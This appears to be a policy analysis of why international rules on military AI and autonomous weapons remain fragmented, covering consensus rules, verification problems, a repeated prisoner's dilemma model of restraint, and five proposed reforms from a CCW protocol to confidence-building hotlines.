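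Governments also choose the mandates. The clause that excludes military AI from the mandate of the UN's scientific panel became stricter during the negotiations, which suggests that some governments wanted it left out. A narrow mandate can therefore result from governments' reluctance as well as cause weak rules.

### Consensus

The consensus rule is a more plausible explanation. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the November conference, noted that consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate, according to JURIST.

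But the Assembly can already decide by majority, and it has not started negotiations either. The main opponents have not changed their positions to suit the forum. The United States opposed a binding result in Geneva, where it has a veto. In 2025 it also voted against both main resolutions in the Assembly, where it has no veto. It declined to endorse the document in A Coruña, even though it could not be outvoted or bound there. Russia has rejected binding rules both in the CCW and at the Assembly's informal exchanges.

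China's behaviour varies more. In 2025 it voted for the Assembly's resolution on military AI but abstained on the one on autonomous weapons, and it did not endorse the last two REAIM documents. The choice of forum may matter to China, which generally prefers the UN to summits that Western allies organise. The content of the texts explains its choices equally well, since the resolution it supported only set up a meeting.

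Positions in a consensus forum are also hard to interpret, because a government that secretly dislikes a treaty can support it in public if it knows that Russia will object. Majority voting might reveal more opponents than the debates in Geneva have.

The CCW's consensus rule also affects other forums, because they wait for the CCW to decide. Just Security describes how, in 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee met in October, but the CCW did not decide on the future of its expert group until November. Supporters of a new UN process had to either propose it before they knew whether it would duplicate the expert group or lose a year. A single state that blocks consensus in the CCW can therefore delay a decision in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

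### Forum shopping

If forum shopping were the main cause, governments would switch forums whenever they expected to lose, and each group of governments would end up with rules it liked.

Austria took autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly after years of slow talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Russia defends the CCW and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum for military AI in general. Both forums work by consensus. Just Security suggests Russia's proposal was mischievous, since the United States would probably oppose it.

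The record only partly supports Benvenisti and Downs. The United States wrote the Political Declaration in a setting it controlled, much as they would predict. But smaller powers started many of the other processes, including REAIM and the Assembly's work on military AI. Since 2025 the United States has mostly been leaving forums rather than looking for better ones. It has even suspended work on the Declaration, which a state shopping for a favourable forum would be unlikely to do with one it had designed.

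Moving to another forum can also produce stronger rules. Supporters of the landmine ban left the CCW and wrote their own treaty, and Cihon and colleagues noted that campaigners were already threatening to do the same with autonomous weapons. The campaigners haven't done so, so a move to another forum can't have caused the lack of a treaty. The threat may be one reason Russia and the United States agreed to let the expert group continue.

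### Rivalry between the major powers

Rivalry predicts that major powers will resist limits on useful technology in every forum, but will accept commitments that cost them no advantage.

None of the five recognised nuclear powers has accepted a new binding limit on software that finds targets, though all five paid for a research centre. The United States and China affirmed human control over nuclear launch decisions, which neither wanted to give up, and promised each other a channel for AI incidents. Pearson describes both countries as increasingly detached from the main international talks, and Horowitz and Kahn report that both sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul.

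JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese foreign policy institute, says that rival approaches to governance increasingly "talk past each other". They differ in terms, time horizons and measures of success. This helps explain why governments can agree on general principles while their practices diverge.

Rivalry alone doesn't explain the lack of coherent rules. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, yet they agreed to limit nuclear missiles and let inspectors count them. Rivalry also doesn't explain why the United States and Russia, which are rivals now, both oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. Both have invested heavily in such weapons and believe they can manage them under existing law.

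The American reversal in the Assembly between 2024 and 2025 is the most informative case. The voting rule was the same in both years, and competition with China was already intense in 2024. The main change was the new administration in Washington, so domestic politics is also a cause. The American position could therefore change again without any reform of the forums.

### Small delegations and fast technology

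Every additional forum requires money and staff, and Just Security warns of "process fatigue". In 2027 a diplomat who follows military AI can expect ten days of expert talks and a three-day CCW meeting in Geneva, a two-day summit in Nairobi and several weeks of the First Committee in New York. The same person may also cover biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, which have had their own UN working groups.

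This burden makes the debate less representative and probably leaves the texts less detailed, but the lack of binding rules has more to do with states that have the resources to attend every forum. Small states are often absent. Most states sent no views for the Secretary-General's report on military AI, and Natorski finds that few states take part continuously in the most important work on AI governance of any kind. But small states did not block the treaty mandate in November.

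Another popular explanation is the speed of technology. Horowitz and Kahn contrast rapid military adoption with UN talks that proceed at a "glacial pace". CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Horowitz's warning that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

The pace of technological change should matter least for old technology, yet states have still not agreed on new rules for the radar-hunting munition and the ship's gun, which have existed for decades. A ban on weapons that target people would not become outdated with each new model, because it depends on what the weapon attacks. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted since 1975 partly because it applies to any method of production.

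The forums' slow pace better explains what they leave out. Language models became useful to intelligence staff long after the Geneva talks had settled on weapons as their subject, and changing a forum's subject takes years. Bringing everything into one large negotiation might be even slower. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut them by 38%.

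The evidence suggests that the major powers' reluctance is the main cause. Consensus rules let those powers block proposals, and the forums' mandates determine where the gaps appear. These causes reinforce each other, so nobody can assign an exact share to each. In Geneva, for example, either a majority vote or a change of policy in Washington and Moscow under the consensus rule would have produced negotiations.

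### How overlap can help

Several forums may still be better than one. Keohane and Victor warn against comparing a real regime complex with an ideal but unattainable treaty. They argue that separate arrangements can adapt more easily and let governments join the parts they accept. They cite studies that found the ozone treaty had cut warming gases by more than the Kyoto Protocol, which states wrote for that purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* likewise advises against waiting for a global framework for AI.

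Overlap between the forums has helped ideas about military AI spread. RSIS (2026) describes the Assembly's resolutions as a way of taking ideas from the REAIM summits to a broader group of states. UNIDIR's *AISE Markers Series* (2026) reports that researchers, companies and diplomats met at a conference in 2025 while the Assembly was collecting governments' views on the subject. UNIDIR organised the conference and so is judging its own work, but it was sensible to bring engineers and diplomats together before governments wrote their submissions.

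Having several forums also makes the effort harder to stop. When the United States suspended the Political Declaration, its endorsers could still discuss testing at REAIM. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) concluded that the CCW remained the leading forum while newer processes were gaining ground. If the expert group fails in 2028, supporters of a treaty can turn to the General Assembly, which will have been passing resolutions on the issue for several years.

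Cihon and colleagues suggest judging whether a set of institutions is organising itself by whether their outputs conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. The outputs of the forums on military AI rarely conflict openly. The forums also coordinate fairly well, since the same governments sponsor REAIM and the Assembly's resolution on military AI, and the Secretary-General's report left autonomous weapons to a separate process. They do worst at filling gaps. REAIM has issued voluntary advice on decision-support systems, but no forum has followed with anything stronger.

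The comparison with climate change is also limited, because partial agreements on weapons can be harder to sustain than partial agreements on emissions. If half the world's countries cut their emissions, everyone benefits a little, including those who did nothing. But armies that give up a weapon may have it used against them by those that keep it, so governments considering restraint want to know whether their rivals are practising it too.

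### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing, without opening the missile or learning how the warhead worked.

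No such measurement exists for a drone's software. A single setting may be all that distinguishes a drone that waits for a pilot to approve the target from one that doesn't, and a technician can change it after the inspectors leave. Reading the code would not settle the matter, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that engineers can't yet reliably interpret. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that current methods for explaining such networks would not convince all experts. An army would also refuse to hand over the code, since a rival could use it to learn how to fool the drone.

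Inspectors could check other things instead, although each of them gives only part of the answer.

| What to check | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and large data centres | Whether a country can train powerful models | A drone can run its targeting software on one small chip |
| A weapon's hardware | Whether it has a radio link, an off switch or a timer that disables it | New software may ignore them |
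| Tests and exercises | How a system behaves in agreed conditions | The army may use another version in war |
| Records of strikes | Who approved a target, when and on what evidence | The army holds the records and can alter or withhold them |
| Staffing of targeting cells | Whether reviewers have enough time | Time alone doesn't ensure care |
| Wreckage | Which parts, and sometimes which software, a weapon used | It becomes available only after an attack |

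Chips attract the most attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, a scarce input that governments can track. Tracking chips suits agreements on the largest models better than agreements on drones. It also depends on a small group of technologically advanced states, and other countries may see it as a way to keep them behind.

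Staffing is a duller subject but bears more directly on the problem. At the average pace of the American strikes on Iran, about 340 targets a day, ten officers working eight-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes to review each target, and two officers would have less than three minutes. An inspector could learn something from such figures without seeing any code, though armies would be reluctant to share them.

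Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Two armies could explain how they test software or announce an exercise with autonomous drones in advance. This would make some misunderstandings less likely, though it wouldn't prove that either army was keeping a promise. Even these measures need some trust. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation in which governments found complex technologies harder to share, because helping properly risked exposing sensitive information.

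### When can mutual restraint last?

Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* argues that rules will lag behind technology as long as countries fear that restraining themselves will put them at a disadvantage against an enemy who doesn't. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this fear depends on whether countries can detect cheating.

Two armies decide in each round whether to limit their AI or race ahead. The table gives A's score, then B's.

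| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both armies would race, but repetition can change this. Suppose both armies promise restraint and one considers cheating in secret. The other detects cheating with probability p in each round, and if it does, both race forever. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. With d = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

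Cheating once gains 5 − 3 = 2 points now. If the other side detects it, the cheat scores 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 points each time. Those losses are worth

2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d/(1 − d).

The cheat suffers them only with probability p. Restraint therefore holds if

p × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, or p ≥ (1 − d)/d.

A plan to cheat in every round until caught gives the same threshold. A detection chance of about 0.11 per round is enough to deter a patient government with d = 0.9, but deterring one with d = 0.6 takes a chance of about 0.67. Below d = 0.5, even certain detection doesn't deter cheating, because the government cares too little about the future. A leader who expects a war next year may be in that position.

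Patient rivals can thus sustain restraint with quite poor inspection, so the methods in the table above would not need to catch every violation. More frequent checks also help, which is one reason Keohane and Victor recommend proceeding in small steps, each depending on what the other side did last. Suppose a government values a point three years from now at 0.6 of a point today. If the armies check each other every three years, each check needs a 67% chance of detecting cheating. If they check every year, the yearly weight is about 0.84 and each check needs only about a 19% chance. The chance of detection over three years is then only 46%, but this is enough because a cheat has less time to profit before the first check.

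The model leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal with software. An ordinary malfunction can look like a forbidden autonomous attack. Let f be the chance that a false alarm ends restraint in a round when nobody cheats, and let p now be the chance of any alarm when someone does. The condition becomes

p ≥ (1 − d)/d + 2f.

False alarms weaken the incentive to comply because honest behaviour no longer guarantees safety from punishment, and an agreement that may collapse by accident is worth less. If f is 3% and d is 0.9, the required detection chance rises from 11% to about 17%. Even if nobody cheats, the agreement has only a 54% chance of surviving 20 rounds (0.97^20). Real governments would probably investigate an alarm or retaliate briefly instead of racing forever. That would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but also make cheating more tempting.

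Reciprocity is harder to maintain with more players. If each army sets off a false alarm in 1.5% of rounds, two armies produce at least one in about 3% of rounds and ten armies in about 14%. An army that catches one cheat must also decide whether to drop its limits towards everyone, including those that kept their promises. Keohane and Victor note that reciprocity works best in small groups whose members can watch and punish each other. This is a reason to prefer talks between the United States and China to a worldwide agreement, but the two countries' restraint might not last if Russia raced.

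The scores are guesses. If secret cheating scored 7 instead of 5, the gain from it would double to 4, and the required chance of detection would also double. At d = 0.9 that chance would still be only 22%, but at d = 0.6 no inspection would be good enough. The armies may also be unequal. If the leading army expects to score 4 when both race, because it thinks it will win, it prefers racing to mutual restraint, and detection makes no difference.

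Nuclear history offers a parallel. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed to lock in America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The same research suggests that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. President Trump's aim of winning the AI race is hard to reconcile with a promise to stay level with rivals.

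## Which reforms could bring the rules together?

Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed five main reforms. Two would create binding law, but most of their supporters want it only for autonomous weapons. The other three could also cover targeting software such as Maven, but armies could ignore the results. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) argue that a norm affects what states do only if the important states will adopt it, others can check compliance and someone can enforce it. None of the five reforms does well on all three conditions.

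### A CCW protocol by 2028

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a protocol on this timetable in October 2026. Seven other states, including Austria, wanted one a year sooner. The ICRC and Secretary-General António Guterres also want a treaty. In November, the CCW's parties adopted a mandate that calls for a report in 2028 but leaves the legal form open.

If the expert group recommends a protocol and no party objects, the protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war each took almost three years to enter into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would bind its first states in 2031.

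The number of countries declaring the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. All but North Korea belong to the CCW, so any of those four can block a protocol there.

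The obvious objection is that Russia and the United States will veto any protocol that would restrict them. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots called a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but the parties adopted such a mandate three weeks later.

Supporters can reply that a mild protocol is worth having if it includes the major powers, because the parties can tighten it later. They did this with mines, adopting weak rules in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. But even the 1980 rules restricted how armies used mines, while a protocol that only repeated existing law would give later conferences little to tighten.

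### A treaty without a veto

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate where no state has a veto. The General Assembly could call a conference that decides by majority, or a group of willing states could hold its own. Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people will now have to pursue binding rules "elsewhere". Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that such states are increasingly prepared to do so. He adds in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the launch of such negotiations depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028.

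Supporters of four earlier treaties got around a blocked forum.

| Treaty | Obstacle | Way around it | Major powers outside | Launched, adopted, in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | In 1996 the CCW agreed only on restrictions | Canada invited willing states to separate talks | United States, Russia, China, India | 1996, 1997, 1999 |
| Cluster munitions | In 2006 the CCW agreed only to more discussion | Norway invited willing states to separate talks | United States, Russia, China, India | 2007, 2008, 2010 |
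| Arms Trade Treaty | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference | The General Assembly adopted the text by vote | United States, Russia, India | 2006, 2013, 2014 |
| Nuclear ban | The Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva, had produced no treaty since 1996 | The General Assembly called a conference that could vote | All nine nuclear-armed states | 2016, 2017, 2021 |

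Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, began the mine ban talks in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not yet exist. The United States joined the final negotiations but left when the other governments refused its exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. Under the CCW's rules, they would have had to grant the exceptions or give up the treaty.

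The mine ban probably influenced some countries that never joined. By the mid-2010s, campaigners who monitor the ban could find only a few governments still laying anti-personnel mines, including Myanmar, North Korea and Syria. The United States had also stopped exporting them, but it did so in 1992, before the treaty existed. This restraint broke down when a large war began. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, although Ukraine had joined the ban.

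Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and political difficulties with export approvals. The United States still had large stocks and began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the treaty, used them heavily. Stigma seems to have restrained countries outside the treaty as long as they had little need for the weapon.

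There is less evidence that the other two treaties affected outsiders. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in 2020, which shows that a major power can change its position. But Russia kept arming Syria. The nuclear ban has not led any of the nine nuclear-armed states to give up a warhead. Some banks and pension funds exclude companies that make nuclear weapons, but a number did so before the treaty.

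### How autonomous weapons differ

Campaigners against landmines used physical evidence to shame governments. A mine in the ground shows that someone laid it, and its markings may show who made it. The wreckage from a drone strike may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so autonomous weapons will be harder to stigmatize, at least without whistle-blowers or captured software.

Parties to the mine ban also had to destroy their stocks, which take years to rebuild. But a party to a treaty on autonomous weapons could keep its drones and remove only the software that selects targets, then reinstall it on the first day of a war.

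Many armies that gave up mines thought they could manage without them, but most armies expect to need autonomy more each year, particularly to counter jamming. The governments closest to Russia have already left the mine ban and would probably hesitate to give up a newer weapon.

Other differences from the nuclear ban make a treaty on autonomous weapons easier to reach. Under the ICRC's proposal, armed forces could keep many of the autonomous weapons they already use. France and Germany, which have advanced arms industries, have said they are ready to negotiate within the CCW. By contrast, none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban.

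*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites 130 governments that have signalled support for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November. Governments can voice support in a debate more easily than they can ratify a treaty. For example, 122 states voted to adopt the nuclear ban, but only 75 had committed to it by December 2026. If the same share of the 98 joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would have about 60 members.

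The best argument against this route is that those members would mostly be countries that don't have the weapons. Supporters of the route can answer that a treaty also restricts countries outside it, through their suppliers and allies. If Germany joined a treaty that prohibited helping others to build banned weapons, a German company could not sell the United States guidance software for those weapons. But Russia and China buy little from such companies, so this pressure would fall mostly on Western armies. Their governments will point that out when they decide whether to join.

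### One permanent UN forum

At the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, most states wanted a new UN process on military AI, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which every UN member can join, according to Just Security. The First Committee could propose the group by majority vote in October 2027, with a first session possible in 2028. The group would cover the whole subject, including decision-support systems, and produce recommendations. The structured dialogue that the committee approved in October 2026 could become such a group.

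China supports a new UN process, and Russia would probably attend, if only to prevent results it dislikes. The current US administration almost certainly would not. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule could make both Russia and the United States more willing to take part, because each could block anything it found unacceptable.

If the sponsors gave every state a veto by requiring consensus, Russia might attend, since it has asked for consensus. The United States is less likely to attend, because it objects to the UN's role itself. It opposed discussing emerging technologies even in the UN Disarmament Commission, where it has a veto.

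Another objection is that a new forum won't consolidate the talks unless older ones close. The General Assembly can't end the CCW talks or the REAIM summits, so the working group could become one more meeting for the same diplomats. The group's defenders can reply that it would at least give decision-support systems a permanent place in the UN, and that the United States could join later. The UN's cyber security talks partly support this reply. A working group open to all members first met in 2019, and by 2025 the United States, Russia and China had all accepted a permanent forum, though not binding rules.

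Majority voting would suit a group that is meant to draft a treaty. Requiring consensus does less harm in a group that only exchanges lessons about testing and incidents, because the other states keep what they have learned even if one state blocks the final report.

### A division of labour among existing forums

Afina reports that many officials at the regional consultations before the A Coruña summit wanted REAIM to continue without duplicating or competing with the UN's work. They saw REAIM as a place to work with companies on putting principles into practice. Sweijs and Romansky want rules to cover the whole chain from production and sale to use in battle, which no single forum covers.

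The forums could start dividing the work without a treaty or a new body. The CCW would keep working on autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly's dialogue would cover decision-support systems. REAIM would collect advice on buying and testing software, while the nuclear powers would discuss early warning among themselves. The organisers of each process could agree on this informally, then write it into their next mandates and summit documents. Each forum would keep its own voting rule.

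Shared definitions are harder to achieve because governments argue for wording that suits their own weapons. UNIDIR's planned glossary can't settle these disputes, but it could show where the existing texts differ. UNIDIR's staff could record which documents cover each of ten familiar systems, such as a ship's gun, the radar-hunting munition and Maven, without requiring any government to give up a legal position.

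A division of labour between the forums would change little overall, since most of them already avoid each other's subjects and still produce no binding limits. It would help most with decision-support systems, if it made one forum responsible for them and set a deadline for a result. Small delegations would also no longer have to sit through the same debate three times.

### Hotlines, shared reviews and common tests

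Two countries can begin confidence-building measures by exchanging letters, and larger groups can agree on common forms and contact points. The measures bind only the countries that adopt them and can take effect within months.

American and Soviet warships and aircraft used to harass each other at sea, sometimes causing collisions. In 1972 the two governments agreed on signals and safe distances and banned mock attacks on each other's ships. Their naval officers met every year to review incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

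An incident hotline needs messages that officers have written in advance and practised sending. If a patrol drone left its planned route and crossed a border, for example, its owner would have to say where the drone was, whether it carried weapons, whether anyone could still control it and what the other side could safely do to stop it. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry such warnings if the two governments extended it to military incidents.

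If governments exchanged their weapons-review practices, they would learn how others apply the law. An army can explain who reviews a weapon, which tests it must pass and what kind of software update leads to a new review without revealing what the weapon can do. A country that has never reviewed a learning system could copy a good procedure. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026) could also help, because national strategies are easier to compare if governments follow the same outline.

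Common testing standards would make error rates comparable. If one supplier reports 2% errors on clear daytime images and another reports 5% on images with smoke and camouflage, the second system may be better. A standard would specify the test conditions and require suppliers to report missed targets separately from false alarms. Testers would have to keep some images secret, since companies could otherwise train their software to pass.

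Such tests might even work between rivals. Sweijs and Romansky mention a project in which Britain and Norway practised verifying that a mock nuclear weapon had been dismantled. The two countries developed equipment that could confirm what was in a container without revealing the weapon's design. Similarly, an inspector could supply sealed test images and receive only the software's score. That would protect the code, but it would not prove that the army used the same version in war.

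In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello argues for checks before purchase, systems that auditors can examine and better communication about incidents. Arguello lists five questions for governments to ask before they sign a contract for military AI, and warns that buyers can become dependent on a foreign supplier. This approach suits countries that import AI, which may have more influence over a supplier before the sale than over any treaty negotiation.

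Campaigners worry, with reason, that governments will offer such steps as a substitute for limits. A state could answer its hotline promptly and still deploy weapons that seek out and attack people. But the steps don't have to delay a treaty, and they could reduce the risk of an accidental clash in the years before one takes effect, including between countries that would never join it.

### How the five compare

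| Proposal | Scope | Major powers | Legal force | Verifiability | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Autonomous weapons | All could join, and almost any could block it | Binding on states that accept it | Weak, since software is easy to change | In force about 2031 |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Probably autonomous weapons | United States and Russia very likely outside, China uncertain | Binding on its parties | Weak for software, better for sales | In force two to four years after launch, at the pace of the mine and cluster treaties |
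| Permanent UN forum | All military AI | China and probably Russia, but not the United States for now | Recommendations | No inspections, but states could report to it | First session in 2028 |
| Division of labour | All military AI, if one forum takes decision support | The same as in each forum now | Nothing new | Nothing new, though reports would be easier to compare | 2027 |
| Confidence-building steps | Whatever the participants choose | Best prospects, since the United States and China have agreed on a channel | Usually voluntary | Partial, since each side can see whether the other replies and reports | Within months |

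Confidence-building steps are the most likely to include rival powers soon. A treaty outside the CCW is the most likely to produce strict law, because its supporters would not need Russian or American consent. A CCW protocol would be better than either if it contained real limits and the major powers joined, but that depends on policy changes in Moscow and Washington.

### Which proposals fit together?

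Confidence-building steps are compatible with all the other reforms. They need engineers, military lawyers and serving officers more than disarmament diplomats, so they take less time from the people who would negotiate a treaty. A permanent UN forum could also develop them. Several states in Geneva wanted a working group to focus on specific topics like these.

A new permanent forum would be compatible with a division of labour only if it replaced an existing process. It could take over the General Assembly's dialogue, while the CCW continued to handle autonomous weapons and REAIM continued to work with companies. If it covered all three subjects, it would compete with the CCW and REAIM. Ten days of meetings a year would nearly double the 13 days that the CCW has already scheduled for 2027, and a mission with one disarmament diplomat would have to choose which meetings to attend.

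A CCW protocol and a treaty negotiated outside the CCW compete most directly, because both need the same sponsors. If Austria opened separate talks in 2027, Russia could say that the CCW's work had become pointless, and cautious supporters such as France and South Korea might stay with the CCW talks in Geneva. If the sponsors wait for the CCW's parties to decide in 2028, they could lose another year, because the First Committee normally meets a month before the parties do.

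They could avoid this with a conditional resolution. In October 2028 the First Committee could approve a treaty conference for 2029 that would go ahead only if the CCW's parties failed to adopt a protocol in November 2028. Cautious governments could vote for it without abandoning the CCW, and Russia and the United States would know that another veto in Geneva would not stop the talks.
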